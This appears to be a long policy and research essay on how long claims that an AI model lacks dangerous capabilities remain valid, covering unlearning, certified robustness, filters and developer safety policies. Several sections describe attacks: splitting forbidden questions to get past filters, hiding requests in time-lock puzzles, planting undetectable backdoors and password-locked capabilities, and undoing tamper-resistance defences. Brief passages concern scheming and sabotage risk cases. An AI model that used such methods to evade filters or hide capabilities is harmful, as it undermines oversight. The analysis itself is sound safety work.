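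The comparison between two worlds applies better to capabilities. A developer can ask how a model would differ if it had been trained without certain documents, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. But differential privacy limits only the difference between the worlds, which is why a study could still harm Alice the smoker. For a dangerous capability, the model's overall level of ability matters too, because versions trained with and without a particular paper could be nearly identical and both able to help someone build a weapon.

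### Certified unlearning

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the definition of differential privacy into a standard for deleting training examples. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data and *M* a procedure that removes the example *x* from the finished model. *M* achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set *T* of possible models,

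e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T*] / Pr[*A*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε.

If ε is small, nobody can reliably tell whether the developer deleted *x* or never used it.

Guo and colleagues achieved this for linear classifiers. Their method moves the parameters in one step to roughly where training without *x* would have put them. The small remaining error could reveal something about *x*, so they hide it by adding noise to the training objective beforehand. The errors accumulate with each deletion, and once they exceed a preset limit the developer has to retrain. In one image-recognition test, accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Removing data took less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain.

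The guarantee also covers later attacks, for the same reason that differential privacy does. Let *g* be anything an attacker does with the model, including fine-tuning it. Then

Pr[*g*(unlearned model) causes harm] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*g*(model never trained on *x*) causes harm].

This holds even for methods nobody has invented yet, and even if the attacker has a copy of *x*. But nobody knows the probability on the right. A model that never saw *x* may have learned the same skill from other examples, or may learn it quickly once an attacker fine-tunes it. Someone has to test that model, and the test produces another dated absence claim.

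Even perfect removal, with ε = 0, would therefore give a developer no more than a model trained without the dangerous documents. O'Brien and colleagues built such models for *Deep Ignorance*. They had to measure by experiment how well the models resisted fine-tuning, and other researchers have since disputed the result. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" for language models, but it accepts that an unlearned model has to lose a capability only to the extent that a model retrained without the data would lack it.

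The proof by Guo and colleagues also requires a training objective with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes later methods that fine-tune a deep network with added noise to obtain similar guarantees. Some make weaker assumptions about the training objective, but the survey still treats certified unlearning for large deployed models as a goal.

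*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to what a capability claim needs, because it certifies the removal of a concept rather than of particular examples. It gives an upper bound on the probability that an image generator will still produce the concept when a program steers its prompts adversarially. But that probability is averaged over randomly drawn prompts, and an attacker will look for the prompt most likely to produce the concept. The bound also depends on the error rates of the two classifiers that judge whether the concept has appeared.

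### Guarantees within a stated distance

A certificate of robustness covers every alteration of an input up to a stated size, including those that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for image classifiers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, has an ordinary classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives that label with probability at least *p*_A and any other label with probability at most *p*_B. Then no alteration smaller than

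*R* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *R* is 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to an input shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the share of votes for each label cannot change much. Differential privacy uses noise in a similar way to hide one person's data, and an earlier proof for randomised smoothing used inequalities from that field.

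The protection involves a large tradeoff. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An alteration of size 1 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

| Size of alteration | Correct, with a certificate up to this size | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
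| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues proved that for any alteration larger than *R*, some classifier with the same vote probabilities would change its answer, so a better analysis of the same votes could not extend the guarantee beyond *R*.

For language models, the main problem is that the guarantee covers only prompts close to one the developer has already checked. A developer could certify that a filter's decision stays the same when someone changes a few words, which would stop some automated attacks, but someone who wants help with malware can rewrite the request completely, translate it or split it up. The certificate also guarantees only that the decision will not change, not that it was correct. With an open-weight model, the user can also leave out the noise that the guarantee depends on.

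### Information leaked over many answers

A guarantee for a single answer may not hold for a series of them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) defines *near access-freeness*, which limits how far a model's response to a prompt can depart from that of a model trained without a given copyrighted work. One way to achieve this is to split the training data in two, train a model on each part and combine the models, so that at least one was trained without the work. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this definition and still let users copy a work word for word. The definition gives no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts, or one whose single prompt draws on the work's ideas.

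Dangerous information can leak in the same way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had a small language model break a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model protected by filters, and combine the answers. They measured how much the attacking model learned. If it gave the correct answer probability *p* before the attack and *p*′ afterwards, the leakage is

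*p*′ · ln(*p*′/*p*).

A rise from 25% to 80% counts as 0.93. The factor *p*′ in front gives less weight to changes that leave the attacker unsure. Without it, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as one from 10% to 90%.

One attacking model gained 0.95 on average by splitting up biology questions that a safety filter had flagged, compared with 0.43 using an established jailbreak method. Splitting also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The same model's advantage on chemistry questions was too small to rule out chance.

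Glukhov and colleagues then proposed a guarantee called (*k*, ε)-information censorship. It requires the expected leakage about any forbidden question to stay below ε over *k* exchanges, whatever the attacker asks. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between them. This bound resembles the composition rule for privacy losses, and they themselves draw the parallel with linkage attacks.

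Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that achieves the bound, modelled on the coin-flip survey. The system returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. To find *t*, divide the leakage permitted per answer by the most that one answer could leak. Suppose one answer can leak at most 0.93 and the developer allows 0.1 over ten questions. If we ignore dependence, each exchange is allowed to leak 0.01, so *t* is about 1.1% and the system leaves nearly 99% of questions unanswered. They also prove that any mechanism of this kind makes the system less useful to honest users, especially those who want to know much the same things as an attacker.

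The guarantee is considerably weaker than differential privacy. The developer has to list the forbidden questions, decide what attackers might already believe and work out the worst possible leak. The composition bound covers only questions chosen without regard to earlier answers, and it limits only an average. In the example, about one question in 93 gets its full answer. This is like an agency occasionally publishing someone's complete record, which differential privacy forbids. An attacker who sends the same question from 90 accounts has a 62% chance of getting the answer at least once, unless the developer can tell that the accounts are linked.

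### Uplift

*Uplift* is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A guarantee modelled on differential privacy would require, for every actor and every way of using the model,

Pr[harm with the model] ≤ e^ε · Pr[harm without the model].

This comparison matters most for safety, and it accounts for the user's tools and knowledge in both worlds. But nobody knows how to build a useful model that provably satisfies it. An agency adds noise so that one person's data barely affect the result, whereas an AI developer wants the model to greatly affect what people can do, and many legitimate tasks need the same skills as harmful ones.

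Uplift has to be measured by experiment. Glukhov and colleagues measured one form of it by comparing an attacking model's answers before and after it consulted a stronger model. Such experiments cover only the actors and methods tested, so a finding of no uplift is itself a claim of absence.

A model's uplift can also rise or fall. A better scaffold raises the probability of harm with the model, while new publications and rival models raise the probability without it. Hossain and colleagues put the leading open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones. A model that gives large uplift when it comes out may therefore add little to the free alternatives a year later, even if better tools have made it more dangerous.

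### What testers and filters cannot do

Some researchers have proved that certain guarantees are impossible. Each result depends on assumptions that limit how far it applies to absence claims.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application. The model can check whether the input contains a valid digital signature and, if so, change its answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the model gives a different answer from one without the backdoor.

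This construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who send inputs and look at the outputs. Someone who can inspect the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from people with full access to the model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain calculations are too slow to carry out.

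A developer could hide a dangerous capability behind such a key, as in the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, but with a password that no tester could find by querying the model. So an outside evaluator who can only query a model cannot rule out hidden behaviour if the developer is untrustworthy. The theorem is less of a concern for a developer testing its own model, because someone has to plant the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could check the training process, including its random numbers, instead of trying to detect the backdoor afterwards. Adding noise to inputs can also disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the triggering changes are.

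*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting backdoors cannot hide them this well. In these attacks, the attacker adds labelled examples to the training data, and the model learns from them which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If the model can learn this rule from the examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attack fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone who does not suspect a backdoor will have none. Attackers can also avoid this weakness by writing the backdoor directly into the parameters.

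Filters also have limits. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (*LLM Censorship*, 2023) start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a forbidden way. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers.

Their second argument is that a user can ask the model to encode its answer, and without the code, a filter cannot distinguish harmless output from encoded forbidden content. Since any text could be the encoded form of any other, a filter that must catch all forbidden content has to block all output. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible encoding accurately, which is realistic if it can run programs.

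The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but it gives little reason to think all filters are useless. The theorem allows even a code in which a bread recipe stands for a bomb recipe, and anyone with the key to that code practically has the bomb recipe already. Ordinary encryption avoids this problem but produces gibberish, which a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues recommend measures from computer security, such as restricting access and monitoring users. They also note that a developer could limit the model to a list of approved replies, though this would make it much less useful.

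*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could hide a harmful request in a normal-looking prompt. The attacker puts the request inside a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open, and encodes the puzzle in the prompt's choice of words. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

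The attack needs a model that can decode such prompts, and Ball and colleagues construct one for the proof, though they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that no fast filter works for every model, but a filter may still work well for a particular one. A related theorem covers filters on the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. It depends on a specially constructed standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access directly. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which goes further than these results justify. The proofs do not rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings, or filters that only make attacks take more time or resources.

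### Claims about an attacker's cost

A developer can make a more modest claim, that no attack below a certain cost will bring the model to a dangerous level. Rosati and colleagues give this idea a precise form in their October 2026 paper. Let τ(θ; *a*) be the number of training steps that attack *a* needs to bring a model with parameters θ to the attacker's goal. A certificate for a family of attacks 𝒜 is a number *B* with

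*B* ≤ τ(θ; *a*) for every attack *a* in 𝒜.

Rosati and colleagues' one-step example shows that the absence of information about a subject cannot justify any useful *B*. In a test on a small language model that had undergone unlearning, they rewrote the parameters without changing any output, and the number of steps needed to restore the skill fell from 280 to 25. A real certificate would have to limit an attacker's progress throughout the attack, and they leave open how to prove such a limit for a large model.

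An earlier paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), describes a more direct method called SpecDef, which greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a model's layers and adds other layers to compensate. The model's outputs stay nearly the same, but fine-tuning becomes unstable because ordinary training steps overshoot, and steps small enough to avoid overshooting have almost no effect. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds. When the numbers were made large enough, training broke down at every speed the researchers tried.

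They also proved that an informed attacker can undo this. If the largest scaling factor in the model is *F*, splitting each layer into *k* layers reduces it to *F*^(1/*k*). A factor of one million falls to 100 when each layer is split into three, and to 10 when each is split into six. The attacker's work grows only in proportion to *k*, while the defender has to multiply *F* many times over to offset the splitting. An attacker who recognises SpecDef can also merge the added layers back into the original ones. The method may therefore prevent accidental misuse, but it gives little security against a skilled attacker.

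Without a proof, a developer can still test how much computation an attack needs, which can be measured as a share of the computation used to train the model. For full fine-tuning of the same model, this share is roughly the number of tokens used in the attack divided by the number used in the original training. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, which would be 0.06% for a model trained on 500 billion. Testing up to 1% would take 5 billion tokens, about 17 times as many. That would be a reasonable target, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to use a new technique typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

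The scale also has an upper limit, because an attacker who can afford 100% can train a similar model from scratch and does not need this one. A safeguard can at most make the dangerous result as expensive with the model as without it, or zero uplift measured in money. The cost without the model may be well below 100%, though, if the attacker can start from another open model or train a new one on the protected model's answers.

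The claim that no attack within a stated budget can make a model do X is easier to test than the claim that the model cannot do X. Outsiders can run attacks up to that budget, and one success disproves the claim. But they can run only the attacks they know. Casper and colleagues note that research on tampering has focused mainly on fine-tuning, while attackers can also edit a model's parameters, remove parts of it or steer its internal signals.

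Estimates of how much training an attacker needs can change considerably with a routine setting. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, with a target score of 60% on the WMDP biology questions. A model protected with TAR, the method designed to resist tampering, reached only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but passed 60% after about 66 steps at a rate 30 times higher. The strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 48% after 510 steps at one rate and passed 60% after about 126 steps at three times that rate. A claim based only on the lower rate would have greatly overstated the training an attacker needs. This attack differed from the one O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

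Claims about the least computation an attack needs go out of date when someone finds a better attack, publishes a useful dataset or tries a setting that earlier testers missed. Cheaper computing does not change an attack's share of the training computation, but it lets more people afford the attack. If a new method reduces the minimum known requirement from 5% of the training computation to 0.5%, the developer knows how much protection has been lost and can work out who could now afford the attack.

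## How AI developers and regulators put dates on their claims

A developer can track the cost of the cheapest known attack only if someone keeps looking for cheaper ones. The leading AI developers have published policies on when they test their models for dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on such policies. All of these rules mainly concern new models, but they differ on whether a better way of eliciting capabilities is a reason to retest an old one.

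### Anthropic's six-month rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Between October 2024 and February 2026 it also had an explicit rule about elicitation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

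- The model's results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by as much as four times the training computation would have improved them.
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

Anthropic called the measure in the first condition *effective compute*. It resembles the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used to compare techniques. The second condition applied to existing models and covered better prompts and scaffolds as well as further training. A model could therefore need a full assessment even if its parameters had not changed. Anthropic counted calendar months because it could not measure how much elicitation had improved.

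In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training and allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. They also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next round, which Anthropic conceded was very difficult.

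If Anthropic could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. For a model already on sale, that meant adding safeguards. If even interim safeguards were impossible, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one.

Under this policy, a claim that a model lacked a dangerous capability lasted about seven months at most, because the next assessment came due after six months and would ideally take no more than one. But staff would check existing models "as needed", so Anthropic had some room to decide whether an old model needed reassessing.

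The interval was originally three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported finishing its latest evaluations three days late. Some had left out basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. In one subject, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. Anthropic doubled the interval to avoid rushed elicitation. It also dropped the buffer and a rule that it spend 1% of computation on elicitation, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date.

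There is a good case for the longer interval, because a test done on time but with poor elicitation is weak evidence. However, the longer interval also means a mistaken finding can stand for twice as long. Dropping the buffer removed a number that outsiders could have checked, although Anthropic says its methods could not support that number.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rewrite, in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. The company now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report describes the risks as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier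 reports.

Scheduled reviews are an improvement for older models, because the reviews happen even if nobody has noticed a reason to reopen the question. But the policy does not require the tests to be new. Anthropic must provide its evaluations and other evidence for each model, and it expects to analyse similar models together.

Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The second case starts a 30-day deadline. Both cases concern new models, and version 3.4 has no equivalent of the rule about six months of elicitation gains. If an outsider found a scaffold that brought out a dangerous capability in a year-old model, Anthropic could publish an update at once, but the policy would not require one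 before the next Risk Report.

A report may describe the situation as it stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later, so the published evidence could be seven months old by the time it is replaced. The August 2026 report used the full 30 days. Anthropic published it on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says it introduced the coverage date so that the reports could be more thorough and stay applicable for several months.

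In the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and expects them to meet its own recommendations for the industry. It adds that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke support this caveat. A statement about jailbreaks is therefore best read as applying only to the attacks known on the coverage date.

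Each Risk Report must also review past changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and missed safety goals. Such a review can reveal serious lapses. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web. The gap was therefore still open when Anthropic issued its February report. The required review does not cover whether earlier findings about capabilities have held up.

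Anthropic has also tried tying how long a conclusion lasts to the kind of model it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own to cause serious harm later. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low and argued that this conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope can show when a new model needs a new argument, but it does not help when people find better ways to use an old model that is still within the scope.

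### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an *alert threshold* on each test, below the level at which the capability would be dangerous. The company assumes that a model below the alert threshold will not reach the dangerous level before the next regular test. If a score of 70 would be dangerous and the company expected scores to rise by no more than 15 points between tests, it would set the alert threshold at 55. It would then assume that a model that scored 50 would stay below the dangerous level until the next test.

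How long such a claim holds depends entirely on the forecast of 15 points. If a new scaffold adds 25 points in a month, the model passes 70 without triggering an alert, because nobody has rerun the test. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, set a target of retesting at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version mentions only regular testing, so a reader cannot tell how long the margin has to last.

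External reviewers said in April 2026 that Google DeepMind's safety case should state how long it remains valid and justify that period. American health-data experts already certify data for a limited time.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties assessments to release decisions. A new assessment is due when a model substantially extends what the company's systems can do, or when OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model so much that the old report no longer fits, for instance by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the parameters. Under the framework, testers should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

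OpenAI's framework is clearer about the limits of elicitation than most such policies. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, and commits OpenAI to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. Better elicitation is therefore a valid reason to reopen a claim. But the framework sets no interval for reassessment and does not specify how large an improvement would count, so an outsider could not easily show that OpenAI had failed to act.

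### The European code and the American laws

The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, has the most complete set of conditions for when to evaluate a model. Under Measure 1.2, developers run quick evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points they define in advance. The code suggests basing these on time, training computation, stage of development, user access, inference computation or the tools available to the model. Developers must also carry out a full assessment before release and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 are met.

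Measure 7.6 concerns the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. A developer has to update it on learning of reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include:

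- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about;
- the model has changed through further training, new tools or more inference computation;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred;
- evaluation methods have materially improved, or new developments cast doubt on the old tests.

The last example covers better elicitation of a model whose parameters haven't changed. Appendix 3 supports this example because it requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. That standard rises as methods improve, so a test that met it at release may no longer meet it a year later.

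Developers must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They may skip this if the model's capabilities have not changed, but the code is ambiguous about what counts as a change. A better scaffold raises the best known score but not the highest score that any method could reach, so a developer could argue that the capability had not changed and no six-monthly update was due. The separate duty to respond to better evaluation methods should close this gap, provided the developer accepts that the improvement is material.

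The developer initially makes that decision, and the public can rarely check it because Model Reports go to the AI Office and developers publish at most a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers' safety policies more than their individual findings. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of their risk assessments. Each developer must state what would trigger an update to its framework and what it counts as a substantial modification to a model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

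In California, a better scaffold does not by itself require a new report, because it does not modify the model. Discovering an overlooked capability does not count as a critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

| Rule | What starts a new assessment | Longest stated interval | Better elicitation of an unchanged model |
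|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of elicitation gains | Six months, plus about a month for testing | Counts, by the calendar |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The next Risk Report, or a significantly more capable or risky model | Six months between reports | Waits for the next report |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The next regular test | None | Covered only by the margin |
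| OpenAI, 2025 | A major new model or a major change in access | None | Counts "as needed" |
| EU code | Anything that materially undermines the old explanation | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Counts if material |
| California | A new or substantially modified model | One year, for the framework | Does not count |

Almost every entry depends on a word such as "significantly", "material" or "major", and the developer is usually the first to decide whether it applies. Two findings by Anthropic from the second half of 2026 show how much this matters.

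### Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, is more precise than many. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

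Using a fixed 2023 baseline removes one source of drift. If Anthropic compared each model with whatever else was available, the model could seem harmless because rival models had improved too. With a fixed baseline, the measured contribution of AI can only grow as models and methods improve.

In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, although the new model came closer to CB-2. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. In a parallel exercise on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same.

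Anthropic weighed this against the model's poor judgement, since it cited papers of little relevance and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. These are obstacles to designing a novel weapon. But the teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic said did not necessarily reflect the model's own ability. If the software held them back, the exercise understated what a team with better tools could do, and someone could build those tools without changing the model. Mythos 5.2 also costs less per token than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the same money pays for a longer attempt.

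Readers thus learned a fair amount about the methods, including the number of participants, the time they had and the main weaknesses in their work, but less about how long the finding should last. The policy does not require an end date for the finding. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, unless Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model first.

Mowshowitz accepts the finding because the improvement over earlier models was modest, but objects to the method, in which Anthropic tests each model, sees somewhat higher numbers and decides whether they are high enough. Mowshowitz expects that at some point a model will make a sudden leap or someone will find a way around the weaknesses that now hold these models back, and this method may not give any warning.

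A leap by a new model should show up when Anthropic tests that model, if the test is good enough. A way around an existing model's weaknesses may appear when no test is due, and version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to run one. Mowshowitz offers no evidence that either is close. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations in the company's case about misaligned models: relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

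### Whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring the other dangers sooner. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly account for much of the speedup. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computation, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, worth an 81-fold increase.

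In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

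In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agrees that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, but it should have stated the margin. That estimate is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that finely. METR's main analysis put the acceleration as of October at 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Brinsa reports. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, "not yet by a factor of 2" was almost as likely to be false as true, and readers of the public report had no way to know this.

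The claim did not last until the next scheduled report. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's findings, Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The next day, Mowshowitz objected that the system card for Mythos 5.2 had still treated the threshold as not met.

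Less than three months had passed since the August report, about half the longest interval the policy allows. The correction came through an outside review and a document for investors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed this threshold. The rule does not require a review of a finding that no model has crossed it, which is the kind of claim that most needs checking, although the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one.

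Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their own AI R&D. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. It worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself.

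In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this work, but published a report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on that conclusion alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

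Anthropic changed the threshold between the February and August reports. In April, it clarified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of its researchers. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, leaving the overall rate level. Both changes make the definition clearer, but "not crossed" referred to a different threshold in August than in February, and readers would have needed the policy's changelog to find that out.

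## How to write a claim with a margin, an end date and conditions for withdrawal

A developer can state the conditions of a finding in the finding itself, so that readers don't have to search a changelog for them. Research on safety cases covers most of what such a claim needs, but offers less guidance on how long the claim should last. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed when and how developers should update a safety case after release among its open research questions.

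### The parts of the claim

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers found it unusually explicit for a public safety argument, but it left three points unclear that DeepMind could have settled in a sentence each. It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident). They also could not tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

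The danger level is harder to state because a test score means little until someone connects it to what people can do. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, evaluators first measure how people with different levels of skill do on the test tasks without the model. They then set the danger level at the point where the model would let a technical non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade up. Volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers, and a developer may be tempted to choose tasks that its model does badly, but the comparison with human skill lets outsiders see what the number means and dispute it.

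*Safety Cases* suggests measuring the margin by also testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is small if the model fails the full task but passes a slightly easier version, and large if it passes only the simplest version.

The table gives a complete claim about an invented model M, which its developer runs on its own servers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M as released on January 4, 2027, tested without its safety training |
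| Task and danger level | Completing cyber tasks that take an expert 8 hours, with 80% success |
| Methods | A plain scaffold, expert prompts, and fine-tuning on worked examples |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| Actor | An amateur who spends no more per attempt than the testers did |
| Result and margin | 80% success on tasks of up to 2 hours, a quarter of the danger level |
| End date | 18 months after the test |
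| Triggers | A known method reaches 4 hours; the developer halves the price; users gain the ability to fine-tune M; someone steals its parameters |
| When the claim lapses | Only vetted customers may use M for cyber tasks until the developer has tested it again |

*Evaluation Cards*, a proposed format for reporting AI tests, would also list who is responsible for keeping the evaluation up to date and how outsiders can report a problem.

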